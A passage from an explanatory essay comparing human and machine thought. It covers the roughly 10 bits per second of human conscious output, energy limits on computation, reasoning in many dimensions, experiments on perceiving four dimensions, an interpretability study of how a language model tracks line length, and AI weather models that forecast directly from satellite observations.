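The main dispute is about what the 10 bits include. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how much uncertainty a person removes each second about the outcome of a task. When someone types, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard they press does not. On a piano, pressing harder changes the music, so force would count too. The rate therefore depends on the task as well as the person. Zheng and Meister accept that it would be hard to define for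 activities such as dancing.

According to The New York Times (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepted the low figure for conscious tasks but objected that including the unconscious signals that control the body would make the total far higher. Angle calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that just describing a person's posture would take about 465 bits a second. Angle's company makes brain implants, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. Zheng and Meister regard variation in posture as noise when it doesn't matter to the task.

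Both sides have a point, because they measure different things. Building a robot body requires the larger number, while the smaller one measures how fast people make deliberate choices. Even if the rate were 465 bits a second, the senses would still be about two million times faster.

That ratio is less mysterious given that the 10 bits a second measure the brain's output, not how much computation it does. Suppose a burglar alarm analyses five million bits of video a second and gives a yes-or-no output once a second. It reduces its input by a factor of at least five million because it is designed to discard almost everything.

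Computers don't speed up human choices much, but they let each choice accomplish more. A person can type a short command in two seconds and start a calculation that runs for a week. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if one person could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, and he called the reason people can't "a deep mystery". A thousand people can think in parallel, which helps, but they have to share their thoughts at the speed of speech.

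A direct link between brain and computer would not necessarily be faster. In the mouse experiment, the Brainfingers interface transmitted less than half a bit per second. Better devices may do much more, but an interface can only transmit choices as fast as the brain makes them. In the same Scientific American article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggested that neural engineering may never be able to bypass the limit on conscious thought. He also said that nobody really knows why the limit exists, so his suggestion is a guess.

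### What digital systems can do instead

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems over biological ones, all of which grow with more or better computers.

AI systems can take in and produce information much faster than people can. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds, which would take a person days. Slow input and output may have benefits too, as the computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that they force people to form deep abstractions. AI systems can also process information faster, by taking less time for each step or by running more steps in parallel. Their working memory can be far larger than a person's, and current systems have already memorized large parts of the internet.

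The other three advantages have no real human equivalent. An AI can move to a better computer, or stop for a year and continue as if nothing had happened. Engineers can copy it along with everything it has learned, whereas a surgeon's successor needs years of training. Copies can also share what they learn almost directly. If they are similar enough, each can learn from different experiences, and all can then adopt the average of the resulting changes. Genewein and colleagues note, however, that a record of what another agent saw and did may not be enough for an agent to learn how to make decisions itself.

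People with computers already have some of these advantages, since they can store and search huge numbers of books. But they still have to read the results, which is why Genewein and colleagues expect AI systems to benefit disproportionately from better hardware.

Comparisons of raw hardware can make the difference in speed look larger than it is. A processor runs through billions of cycles a second, while a neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, sends an average of a few signals a second. Signals travel at about 100 metres a second in the fastest nerves and about 200 million metres a second in optical cables. But a large language model may need a hundred billion operations or more to produce one word. It might therefore write tens or hundreds of words a second, while a person speaks two or three. That is a big advantage, but far smaller than the million-fold or greater differences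 in hardware speed.

A larger working memory might also mean less than it seems to. Halford's participants could see every bar of the graph and still failed, so having access to information isn't the same as relating it. A model that can hold a thousand pages in its working memory far exceeds Cowan's limit, but it may not be able to relate more than four variables in a single step. Testing that would take an experiment more like Halford's.

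### The physical ceiling

Physics limits what a brain or a computer can do with a given amount of power. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. This minimum, called Landauer's bound, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature (310 kelvins). The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) divides this power by the bound to get a maximum of 6.7 × 10^21 erasures a second, or about 78 billion for every neuron.

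The gap between this ceiling and the brain's actual rate depends on what one counts. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and five bits a signal, which gives roughly 10^17 operations a second. The same method gives about 10^16 if one uses Zheng and Meister's figure of a few signals a second for the cortex. One could instead count each neuron's output once, rather than once for every synapse that receives it. Zheng and Meister put this output at about 10 bits a second for a neuron in the cortex. If all 86 billion of the brain's neurons sent that much, the total would be about 10^12 bits a second. The ceiling is 67,000 times the largest of these estimates and nearly eight billion times the smallest.

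The units don't match exactly either. Landauer's bound applies to erased bits, while a signal at a synapse is closer to a small multiplication, because its effect depends on the strength of the connection. A conventional chip would erase many bits to do the same job. In principle, engineers could also design circuits that avoid erasing information, and Landauer's bound would then not limit how much they compute. On the other hand, the brain uses part of its 20 watts to keep its cells alive, and a machine that has to be fast and reliable needs far more than the minimum energy. The comparison shows that the brain is a long way from the physical limit, but we can't use it to work out how much more thinking could be done with 20 watts.

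Current computers are even further from Landauer's minimum than the brain is. A supercomputer that does 10^18 operations a second draws roughly 20 megawatts, so each operation takes about 2 × 10^-11 joules, almost seven billion times the minimum. If the brain does 10^16 operations a second, the supercomputer uses a million times the brain's power to do a hundred times as many operations. AI chips that use less precise arithmetic are at least ten times as efficient as this. Genewein and colleagues accept that analogue computation, which doesn't reduce everything to ones and zeros, could be more energy-efficient in principle. For now, machines outdo the brain mostly by being bigger and using more power, since a data centre isn't limited by the size of a skull or the energy a body gets from food.

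Physics also sets an outer limit on computation. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations since it began. That is too few to try every combination of settings for 400 on-off switches, so no machine could solve every problem by brute force.

Room for more computation does not by itself show that there is room for a new kind of thought. As with Vinge's dog, if the brain's wiring prevents people from taking in a five-way interaction as a whole, extra speed would only let them finish the 31 subtractions sooner. A machine also might not need much extra computation to relate more variables than people can. A graph of a twenty-way interaction would have 2^20 bars, about a million, and an ordinary laptop can do about that many subtractions in well under a second. The laptop does this without understanding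 the result, and it is unclear how much more a mind that took in all twenty variables together would learn.

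## What would it mean to reason in many dimensions?

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that people can't think in 14 dimensions, but he didn't explain what such thinking would involve and left superintelligence for "a whole other debate". Thinking in many dimensions could mean at least four things:

- picturing a space with more than three dimensions, as most people can picture a box and turn it round in their heads
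- proving things about such a space by algebra, without picturing anything
- keeping track of many quantities that affect one another, such as the doses of several drugs
- computing with long lists of numbers, as the neural networks behind today's AI models do all the time

People are poor at picturing spaces with many dimensions but can prove a great deal about them. They can keep track of only a few interacting variables, and they leave long lists of numbers to computers. A machine could be excellent at one of these tasks and hopeless at another. For example, skill with long lists of numbers would be little evidence that it could picture a space with many dimensions.

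A dimension is one independent quantity needed to specify a point. A position on a map takes two numbers, and a drone's position takes three because it includes height. A point in 14-dimensional space is a list of 14 numbers, and the rules of geometry apply there almost unchanged.

### A ball in a 14-dimensional cube

By Pythagoras's theorem, a square with sides of length 1 has a diagonal of √2, about 1.41. A cube with the same sides has a diagonal of √3, about 1.73. A 14-dimensional cube has a diagonal of √14, about 3.74, and 2^14 = 16,384 corners, compared with eight for an ordinary cube.

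The largest ball that fits inside a cube fills less of it as the number of dimensions grows. In two dimensions, the largest circle that fits inside a square covers 78.5% of it. In three dimensions the ball fills 52.4% of the cube, and in 14 dimensions it fills only about 0.004%.

This figure comes from the formula for the volume of a ball of radius 1 in an even number of dimensions n, which is π^(n/2)/(n/2)!. The exclamation mark means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n/2. For n = 2, the formula gives π, the area of a circle of radius 1. For n = 14, it gives π^7/7! ≈ 3,020/5,040, or about 0.599. The ball inside our cube has a radius of 1/2, which halves its size in each of the 14 directions, so its volume is about 0.599/2^14 = 0.599/16,384, or about 0.000037. The cube's volume is 1, so the ball fills about 0.0037% of it.

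Algebra can also explain why the ball is so small. If the centre of the cube is at zero, each coordinate of a point lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The point is inside the ball if the squares of its coordinates add up to less than 1/4. For a randomly chosen point, each square averages 1/12. The average sum is therefore 1/6 in two dimensions, which is under the limit, and exactly 1/4 in three, which fits with a ball that fills about half the cube. In fourteen dimensions it is 14/12, nearly five times the limit, so hardly any points are inside the ball.

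Someone who follows this argument knows that the ball is tiny and why, without being able to picture it. A mind that could picture the cube might find the result as obvious as we find the gaps around a football in a box. But the algebra has the advantage of also working in a thousand dimensions.

Mathematicians have solved much harder problems in spaces they can't picture. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that an arrangement called the E8 lattice is the densest way to pack equal balls in eight dimensions. Its balls are centred on the points whose eight coordinates add up to an even number and are either all whole numbers or all halfway between whole numbers. The balls fill π^4/384 of the space, about 25%, and each touches 240 others. Although the lattice is easy to define, proving that nothing could be denser was hard. Viazovska did it by constructing a function that rules out any better arrangement.

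In three dimensions, the sphere-packing problem is about stacking oranges, which anyone can picture. Yet the proof Thomas Hales announced in 1998 ran to about 250 pages and relied on large computer calculations, while Viazovska's proof for eight dimensions took about two dozen pages. Eight dimensions allow an unusually symmetrical arrangement, and that symmetry helped more than being able to picture the problem. So a machine that could picture eight dimensions wouldn't necessarily be better than people at proving things about them.

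### Can people learn to picture a fourth dimension?

Some mathematicians say they can picture four dimensions, but such reports are hard to check. In 2008, Aflalo and Graziano tested the ability with a computer game in *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*. Five adults practised at home on four-dimensional mazes, drawn in perspective on a flat screen just as an ordinary video game draws three-dimensional scenes. The fourth dimension ran from "hot" to "cold", with red and blue shading to help players follow it. Despite these labels, it was a direction in space, and players could rotate it to point left, up or straight ahead.

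Each maze had four straight corridors joined by three right-angled bends. One bend went left or right, one up or down, and one hot or cold. At the end, players had to aim at the starting point, which they could no longer see, and the program showed them how many degrees they had missed by.

Random aiming would miss by 90° on average. Aflalo and Graziano also simulated a player who sensed three dimensions perfectly but not the fourth, and so ignored one of the four corridors. This player missed by 28° on average. (If all four corridors are equally long, ignoring one gives an error of exactly 30°.) Four of the five people did better. After 52 to 194 mazes, their average errors over the last ten ranged from 7.6° to 16.8°. Two of them ended up more accurate in four dimensions than in three. The fifth stopped playing with an average error of 28.1°.

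The four successful players improved in two stages. One player's average error stayed at about 46° for some 120 mazes, then fell to about 16° over the last 50 or so. Aflalo and Graziano suggest that players first relied on their sense of three dimensions and then gained some insight into the fourth.

However, the 28° benchmark is a little too easy to beat. The simulated player always ignored the first corridor, but one who ignored the shortest corridor instead would miss by only about 20°. All four human players' averages are still below 20°, though the weakest player's margin is too small to be convincing over ten mazes.

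A more serious objection is that players could have solved the mazes without any feeling for four-dimensional space. *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020) reviews the experiments and reports an argument by the psychologist Frances Wang that algebra is enough. Aflalo and Graziano had ruled out simple tricks because every turn mixes the dimensions. When a player turns left, for example, whatever was in front is now on the right. But players could keep track of this with a list of four numbers, one for each direction, because each right-angled turn just swaps two of the numbers and reverses the sign of one. Four numbers are about as many as people can hold in mind, and the corridors were only three to six blocks long, so players could count them. Nobody knows whether any players did this, because the experiment didn't establish what strategies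 they used.

Other researchers have tried tasks that might be harder to solve this way. Ambinder and colleagues (2009) used virtual reality to show four adults a series of three-dimensional slices through four-dimensional objects, and asked them to judge distances and orientations without feedback. According to Ogmen and colleagues, the true values accounted for between 29% and 81% of the variation in the answers, depending on the person and the task. Wang objected that distance is a one-dimensional property and orientation a two-dimensional one, even in a four-dimensional object.

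She therefore asked three adults to judge hypervolume, the four-dimensional equivalent of volume. Their answers again rose with the true values, but researchers still dispute whether the task requires a four-dimensional mental picture. Larger objects generally cast larger shadows, so people might do fairly well by judging the size of the three-dimensional projection.

Miwa and colleagues (2018) gave 12 people up to three hours to explore a four-dimensional cube, or hypercube, from different viewpoints. Eight of them then reached at least 70% of a set of checkpoints in the four-dimensional space. In a second test, participants saw views of a cube with differently coloured sides and answered questions such as which colour was opposite green. Seven of the 12 scored at least 70%. In earlier maze experiments at UC Irvine, some people also learned to take four-dimensional rotations into account,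 but others didn't.

The most recent of these experiments led to weaker claims. In *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces*, He, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) showed students pairs of moving objects in virtual reality and asked which one was keeping its shape. After excluding one participant who was close to guessing, they found no significant difference in accuracy between ordinary cubes and hypercubes. The remaining five were right at least 90% of the time when they could move their heads. But with so few people, a real difference could easily go undetected, and the difference in the head-movement experiment only just missed statistical significance. Accuracy didn't improve significantly between sessions, so participants may have been using visual skills they already had. He, Nguyen and colleagues call the result "3 1/2 D perception" and don't claim that anyone had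 a full four-dimensional experience.

Part of the disagreement is about what would count as success. Wang and Street (2013) argue in *What counts as the evidence for three-dimensional and four-dimensional spatial representations?* that doing better than chance at new shortcuts or spatial reasoning tasks is enough, even if a person codes each dimension separately. By this standard people can represent four dimensions, but someone who kept a list of four numbers would also pass, so it can't show that anyone pictures the space. Ogmen and colleagues mention experiments showing that people wearing goggles that turn the world upside down can learn to cycle through city streets, though the world generally still looks upside down to them. Similarly, people could learn to navigate a four-dimensional maze without ever seeing it as four-dimensional.

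The evidence suggests some people can learn to act competently in four dimensions after a few hours of practice. This weakens the idea that the brain is built rigidly for three, but it gives little reason to expect anyone to learn to do the same in 14. An object can rotate in three independent ways in three dimensions, six in four, and 14 × 13/2 = 91 in 14. A player in a 14-dimensional version of the maze would have to keep track of 14 lengths, far more than people can hold in working memory.

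Even a much larger brain couldn't picture 14 dimensions by storing an image point by point. An image with ten points along each side needs 100 points for a square and 1,000 for a cube, but 10^14 for a 14-dimensional cube. Even this very blurry image would have about as many points as the human brain has synapses. A mind that handled such spaces well would have to represent the important shapes and relations and leave out nearly everything else.

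### Fourteen variables at once

A dimension can be any measurable quantity, not just a direction in physical space. If a doctor takes 14 measurements from every patient, each patient is a point in a 14-dimensional space, and patients with similar results are close together. Suppose the normal range for each measurement covers 95% of healthy people, and the measurements are independent. Then only 0.95^14, or about 49%, of healthy people are normal on all of them. The other 51% fall outside the normal range on at least one, for much the same reason that most points in a high-dimensional cube lie outside the largest ball that fits inside it.

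A problem with many variables can be easy if the variables don't affect one another. A shopping bill with 14 items has 14 variables, and people add them up one at a time. Problems get hard when the effect of one variable depends on the others. If a patient might take any selection of 14 drugs, there are 91 possible pairs and 16,384 possible selections. Halford's participants did no better than chance with just five interacting variables.

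Those 16,384 selections correspond to the corners of a 14-dimensional cube. Each coordinate stands for one drug and is 1 if the patient takes it and 0 if not, and an edge connects any two selections that differ by a single drug. Someone who looks at a graph of two drugs can see where the dangerous doses are. A mind that could picture the 14-dimensional cube equally well might see which regions were dangerous, and notice that some drug was safe unless taken with three others.

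A simple program could find the dangerous combinations by searching a complete table of results, without picturing anything. But real patients will have tried only a small share of the combinations, so the harder task is to use those results to judge how dangerous the untested ones are.

### The geometry inside language models

A language model represents each piece of its input text as a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and transforms these vectors step by step. Mathematically, each vector is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. However, research on what the vectors contain gives good reasons to doubt that such models already think in thousands of dimensions.

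*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model from the AI company Anthropic, decides where to end a line of text. If a document's lines have at most 50 characters, the model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. A person writing by hand can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only a sequence of numbers that stand for words and parts of words. It has to work out how many characters it has used, how long the lines are and how long the next word will be.

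The researchers averaged the model's internal vectors at each character position in a line, from 1 to 150, which gave them 150 points. The points formed a twisting curve, a little like a corkscrew, rather than the straight line they would form if the model stored the count simply as a larger or smaller number. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between the points. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the vector with the average for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break, which shows that the model uses this curve.

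Gurnee and colleagues give reasons why it helps a model to represent one number in six dimensions. If 150 counts lie on a straight line, they must either be so close together that the model confuses neighbouring counts, or stretch over an enormous range, which makes the model's calculations harder. Giving every count its own dimension would avoid this but use 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps nearby counts reasonably distinct while using far fewer.

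The second reason is that the model can rotate a curve. Another curve represents the maximum line length. Attention heads, the parts of the model that compare one place in the text with another, rotate the two curves so that they match when the current count is slightly below the maximum. A close match means the line is nearly full. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads that respond most strongly at different distances from the maximum.

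Finally, the model has to compare the space left with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in directions nearly at right angles to each other, like the axes of a graph. A flat boundary can then separate the words that fit from those that don't, which makes the decision easy to compute.

The model uses these six dimensions to represent a single quantity, how far along a line it has got. A representation can therefore have far more dimensions than what it represents. Other researchers have found similar curves for the colours of the rainbow, the dates of the year and the years of the twentieth century, which are also one-dimensional.

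A system can be described by a long list of numbers without being able to reason in that many dimensions. A 12-megapixel colour photo is a list of 36 million numbers, so it is one point in a space with 36 million dimensions, but it shows an ordinary three-dimensional scene, and taking it requires no understanding of 36-million-dimensional geometry. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, so a full description of their activity at one moment would be a list of 86 billion numbers. If the length of the list determined how many dimensions a system could think in, people would think in far more dimensions than any language model. Ogmen and colleagues argue that although the brain represents an object's brightness, hue and texture as well as its position, that doesn't mean it can represent a space with extra dimensions.

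Long vectors give a model room to represent many variables together, and it might use that room for relations that people can't hold in mind. The line-breaking study doesn't show a model doing this, since counting characters is well within human ability, but it doesn't rule it out either. Gurnee and colleagues could find the curve because they knew which quantity to look for, and they say the method becomes difficult with more complex concepts. If a model represented 14 interacting variables on a complicated surface, researchers could easily miss it unless they already suspected which variables were involved.

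### What a real advantage would look like

People already deal quickly and reliably with a 14-dimensional space when they move both arms. Each arm has about seven independent ways to move: three at the shoulder, one at the elbow, one in the twist of the forearm and two at the wrist. The posture of both arms is a point in this space, and anyone who catches a ball with both hands finds a good path through it in under a second. Recognizing a face is similar, because it depends on many small relations between features that most people couldn't list.

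People can't transfer these skills to unfamiliar problems. Nobody can use the part of the brain that coordinates their arms to judge a combination of 14 drugs or the settings of a chemical plant. For unfamiliar variables, people need algebra, graphs of two or three quantities at a time, or a computer program. A machine would have a real advantage if it could judge any new set of 14 interacting variables as quickly and reliably as a person judges how to catch a ball. It would have to be right about combinations it hadn't seen before, not just recall ones it had.

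Reasoning about 14 variables at once might be only a convenience, since people with computers can often check every combination. But the number of combinations doubles with each added on-off variable, and no computer could check every combination of 100 in a realistic time. People can still solve many problems of that size if they find a pattern that lets them skip most of the search. A machine that reliably found such patterns where people and their software couldn't would exceed what people can do even with their tools.

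AlphaFold comes close to reasoning in many dimensions, but only about molecules. A protein's shape depends on how hundreds of its parts attract and repel one another, and AlphaFold can often predict that shape in minutes without trying every possible one. Superintelligent thinking in 14 dimensions would mean doing something similar with whatever variables a new problem involved.

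## What would it mean to take in sensor data directly?

Hassabis's other example of an ability "truly beyond human" was plugging weather satellites into the brain. A brain connected this way might simply receive more data each second than its eyes and ears supply. It might gain a new sense, so that moisture over the Atlantic had its own feel, as warmth on the skin does. Or it might form beliefs about the weather from the satellites' readings, without relying on a map that other people had designed. A system can have one of these without the others. A video recorder, for example, takes in a lot of data but forms no beliefs about it.

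### How much human senses take in

People already receive plenty of data. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), by Koch and colleagues, estimates from recordings of guinea-pig retinas that a human eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second. The eye's colour-sensing cells could transmit far more, 1.6 billion bits a second.

The optic nerve could carry all the observations behind a global weather forecast. Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *From space to forecast*, report that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives about 800 million observations a day, or 9,300 a second. If each one takes 100 bits, including its place and time, the total is less than a million bits a second, under a tenth of what one eye sends. People act on only about 10 bits a second, which would limit what they did with a satellite feed but wouldn't stop it from reaching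 them.

The larger difference is in the kind of data. The eye reduces all visible light to the responses of three types of colour-sensing cell. IASI, an infrared instrument on European weather satellites, records 8,461 separate channels for each spot it measures, which together carry information about temperature and humidity at different heights. Forecasters can turn a few channels at a time into coloured images, but no screen can show them thousands at once, because the eye has only three types of colour sensor.

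### Can people acquire a new sense?

In 1969 the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues described a dental chair with 400 vibrating tips in its back, arranged 20 by 20. The tips reproduced the picture from a television camera as a pattern of vibrations on a blind person's skin. With practice, participants could recognize ordinary objects such as a telephone, provided they moved the camera themselves. They stopped noticing the tickle on their backs and began to perceive objects in front of them. Bach-y-Rita later described a participant who threw up his arms and lurched backwards when someone zoomed the lens without warning.

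If each tip is either on or off, one picture contains at most 400 bits, so the brain can build a scene from very little information. But the chair gave people a coarse version of sight by another route, not a new kind of information.

Magnetic north is closer to Hassabis's example, because people have no conscious sense of it. In *Beyond Sensory Substitution* (2005), Nagel and colleagues gave four people a belt with 13 motors, linked to a compass so that the motor facing north always vibrated. After six weeks, two of the four said that their experience of space had changed. The same laboratory later had nine people wear a belt for seven weeks, and wearers again reported changes. These reports are weak evidence, because everyone knew what the belt was meant to do. The signal is also tiny, since a choice among 13 positions carries only 3.7 bits.

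Brain implants might one day carry more, but most published rates measure how fast a device can read from the brain. In 2024 Neuralink reported that its first participant had moved a cursor at 8 bits a second. A speech implant described in 2023 produced 78 words a minute, or about 6.5 bits a second by the method Zheng and Meister use for typing. In 2025 the company Paradromics claimed more than 200 bits a second, based on playing sounds to sheep and identifying the sounds from activity in the animals' auditory cortex.

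A satellite sense would have to write to the brain instead. In a 2020 experiment, Beauchamp and colleagues traced letter shapes on people's visual cortex with electrical pulses, and participants recognized up to 86 shapes a minute. Even if each shape could have been any of 26 letters, that is under 7 bits a second, so for now the eye is a far better way to get data into the brain. An implant would need to be more than 100,000 times faster to deliver ECMWF's observations, and nobody knows whether a brain could learn to interpret them.

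"Not yet" is therefore too cautious for a simple new sense, which people can already get from a device worn around the waist. For a full satellite feed, "not yet" implies that it will eventually be possible, which is a guess about both engineering and the brain.

### How satellite readings become a weather map

Satellites don't measure the temperature of the air. An infrared instrument such as IASI measures radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere, which depends on temperature, humidity, cloud and the surface below. Many different atmospheres could produce the same reading. Forecasters therefore combine the readings with a forecast they already have, a process called data assimilation:

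1. A physics-based model runs forward from the last estimate of the atmosphere to give a first guess of the temperature, wind and humidity at every point on a global grid.
2. Software calculates what each instrument would have measured if the guess were right.
3. It compares these values with the real measurements.
4. It adjusts the guess to fit the measurements better, trusting each source according to how large its errors usually are and keeping the result consistent with physics.
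5. The adjusted grid, called the analysis, becomes the starting point for the next forecast.

Suppose the first guess for one place is 10°C, with a typical error of 1°C, and a measurement implies 12°C, with a typical error of 2°C. The best estimate is the temperature x that minimizes (x − 10)²/1² + (x − 12)²/2², which is 10.4°C. The estimate stays close to the guess because the guess is more reliable, but the typical error falls to about 0.9°C. Satellites measure radiation, so for them the second term compares the measured radiation with the radiation that each possible atmosphere would emit, which the software needs a formula to calculate.

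ECMWF does this for over 20 million observations in each 12-hour cycle. Its grid has points about 9 km apart and 137 levels, according to *GraphDOP* (2024), a paper on a system that doesn't use a grid. *Learning from nature* (2025) explains that the model's physics fills the gaps where observations are missing. Adding an instrument can still make a visible difference. ECMWF began assimilating cloud radar data from the EarthCARE satellite on 10 June 2026, according to ESA's *A first*. In one example, the radar data made the model's representation of a thunderstorm more than 18 km tall much more accurate.

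The analysis is a summary designed by meteorologists, who chose its variables and wrote the equations that connect them to the readings. Some information is lost in the process. In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues attribute the loss to simplified formulas, poorly known uncertainties and the large volume of satellite data.

Most AI weather models still start from this grid. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) started three well-known models, ECMWF's AIFS, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, from the same ECMWF analyses. AIFS also learned from such grids, including ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, *AIFS*, 2024). ECMWF has run AIFS operationally since February 2025, and *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) found it more accurate than the physics-based model for the vast majority of variables and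 lead times. But AIFS still relies on the physics-based system for its estimate of the current weather.

### Forecasting without the map

Aardvark Weather, which Allen and colleagues described in Nature in 2025, takes in readings from satellites, weather stations, ships and balloons and produces a global forecast without data assimilation. It used about a tenth of the data that conventional systems use, yet beat the main American global forecast on several variables. Its local forecasts were useful up to ten days ahead. However, it was first trained on ERA5, so it works without the human-designed grid only after learning from decades of such grids.

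ECMWF's GraphDOP goes further, because it learned from observations made from 2004 to 2021 without any gridded analyses. It takes in 12 hours of observations and predicts what the instruments will measure over the next 12 hours, then uses its own predictions as input to forecast further ahead. Inside the model, each observation feeds into the nearest of 40,320 points spread around the globe, and 1,024 numbers describe the conditions at each point. The meteorologist Ángel Rivera, writing about ECMWF's whole line of research in *Predecir el tiempo directamente desde las observaciones* (2026), points out that the numbers inside such a system need not correspond to temperature, wind or humidity. They only have to be useful for prediction.

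GraphDOP can predict any type of measurement for any place and time, including places with no instrument. For instance, few weather balloons fly over the Pacific, but GraphDOP can predict winds there in detail because it has learned how winds relate to what satellites record.

Boucher and colleagues compared an improved version of GraphDOP with ECMWF's physics-based model at the same resolution for June 2022. At the start of the forecast, GraphDOP's typical error for the temperature two metres above the ground was 1.8°C, against 2.4°C for the physics-based model, and it remained more accurate until about day four. Its forecasts of wind near the ground were better for all ten days. Higher up, outside the tropics, the two were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the physics-based model was better. GraphDOP's errors there were larger in winter. Part of its advantage near the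 ground may come from the comparison itself, because GraphDOP learned to predict station readings, while a physics-based model predicts averages over a whole grid square, which may differ from conditions at the station.

Its successor, AIFS-DOP, took one working day to reconstruct the weather of 1981 to 2022 from observations alone. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that its errors for upper-level winds were close to those of ERA5 at the same resolution. The reconstruction made hurricanes too weak and dry regions too humid. ECMWF now also runs a prototype in real time. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the prototype steps through the latest 30 hours of observations before each forecast, and that the forecast is ready within minutes of the newest observations arriving.

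Even these systems receive signals that have been partly processed. GraphDOP's satellite data are already calibrated into physical units, and its developers used ERA5 to remove gross errors from some of the other observations. They left out winds that forecasters infer by tracking clouds, because estimating the clouds' height usually requires a physics-based model. The newer prototype includes those winds, so its input is less raw than GraphDOP's in that respect.

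Other groups are trying similar things. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) introduces ObsCast, a regional system that uses no physics-based model at any stage. *Earth-o1* (2026) reports wind-speed errors about 8% lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based model for forecasts 18 to 96 hours ahead. But *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) warns that observations are sparse and vary in accuracy, and that the full state of the Earth is hard to capture without a model to fill the gaps.

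Google DeepMind has combined the two approaches. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, now in operational use, that takes in two recent analyses and the last 12 hourly satellite images of the globe, in 11 channels of visible and infrared light. The latest analysis is always between six and 12 hours old, while the latest image is about an hour old. In short-range forecasts of temperature at weather stations it had never seen, the system's error score was up to 30% lower than its predecessor's.

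| System | What it learned from | What it starts a forecast from |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS | Grids | The latest grid |
| WeatherNext 3 | Grids, satellite images, rain estimates, cyclone records and station readings | Recent grids and satellite images |
| Aardvark | Grids, then observations | Observations |
| GraphDOP | Observations | 12 hours of observations |
| AIFS-DOP prototype | Observations | 30 hours of observations |

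GraphDOP and its successor are the clearest examples so far of machines that turn sensor readings into a view of the world without a human-designed summary in between. They do this only for weather, and they can't discuss or explain their predictions.

### Learned summaries and designed senses

AlphaEarth Foundations, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, does something similar for the land. It combines optical images, radar, laser measurements of height and several other sources into 64 numbers for each ten-metre square of ground for each year. In Google DeepMind's tests, which included mapping crops and land cover from a few labelled examples, its error rate averaged about 24% lower than that of the alternatives. People chose how many numbers to use and which sources to combine, but training determined what the numbers represent. Another program can use these numbers without processing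 the original data, much as the rest of the brain uses the output of the visual system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed designing such a sense. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, written in 2002 and published in 2007, he argued that a sensory modality includes the processing of a sensor's signals as well as the sensor itself. In human vision, the eye detects light, and the brain's visual system finds the edges, surfaces and objects on which concepts are built. He argued that an AI could have a similar modality for program code, whereas human programmers have to use abilities that evolved for other purposes.

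A programmer may need an hour of following code line by line to find a fault in which one part of a program uses a value after another part has changed it. The same person can tell at a glance that a cup is about to fall off a table. A mind with Yudkowsky's modality might find the fault just as obvious.

Language models have since learned to write a great deal of working code from text alone, so programming doesn't require a specially designed sense, though one might still help. GraphDOP's senses are partly designed and partly learned. Its engineers built a separate input stage for each instrument, and each stage learned what to extract during training.

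### Would a tool do just as well?

A language model can forecast rain by querying a weather model and reading the answer, as a person can with a phone. If only the right answer matters, taking in sensor data directly may add nothing.

The satellite images in WeatherNext 3 partly support this view. They allow it to make a new forecast every hour instead of every six hours. Rasp and colleagues found that this added two to three hours of lead time for rain, about what they expected, since hourly forecasts start from data that are three hours fresher on average. A language model that called WeatherNext 3 as a tool would get the same benefit. However, WeatherNext 3 also forecast humidity at middle and upper levels much better than its predecessor did, which Rasp and colleagues take as a hint that the images contain additional information.

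Native access would matter more for questions that nobody has thought to ask, because a tool returns the quantities its designers chose. Suppose that a faint pattern across several infrared channels tended to appear two weeks before a crop disease. A mind that asked its tool only for temperature and rainfall would miss it, while one that learned from the channels and the crop records together might find it. If the tool instead returned all 8,461 channels, it would be acting as a sensor, and the mind would need something like a sense to interpret the data.

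A sense also works continuously. The north-finding belt gives its wearer no more information than a pocket compass would, but the wearer doesn't have to decide to check it. People who only look at a compass when they feel lost won't notice that a street they thought was straight has been curving for a mile. A tool can send alerts, but someone has to choose in advance what should trigger them.

A tool is probably enough when people know what they want to find out. The argument for a direct connection is that a mind could make discoveries by combining sensor data with everything else it knows. Current weather models can't show whether this would happen, because they are trained on little besides weather data.

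### Do wide senses make for shallow thought?

In *The Atomic Human* (2024), Neil Lawrence estimates that people can exchange about 2,000 bits a minute, while machines can exchange about 600 billion, or 300 million times as many. He argues that because people can share so little, they have to work out what others know and intend, and reduce their own thoughts to a few words. He worries that a machine that can send everything has less need to decide what matters.

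Genewein and colleagues explain this using Lawrence's embodiment factor, the number of operations a system can do for each bit it takes in or sends out. If the brain does 10^16 operations a second and speech carries 39 bits a second, a person's factor is about 2.6 × 10^14. A chip that does 10^14 operations a second and exchanges 10^11 bits a second has a factor of 1,000, so it can do far less computation per bit than a person can.

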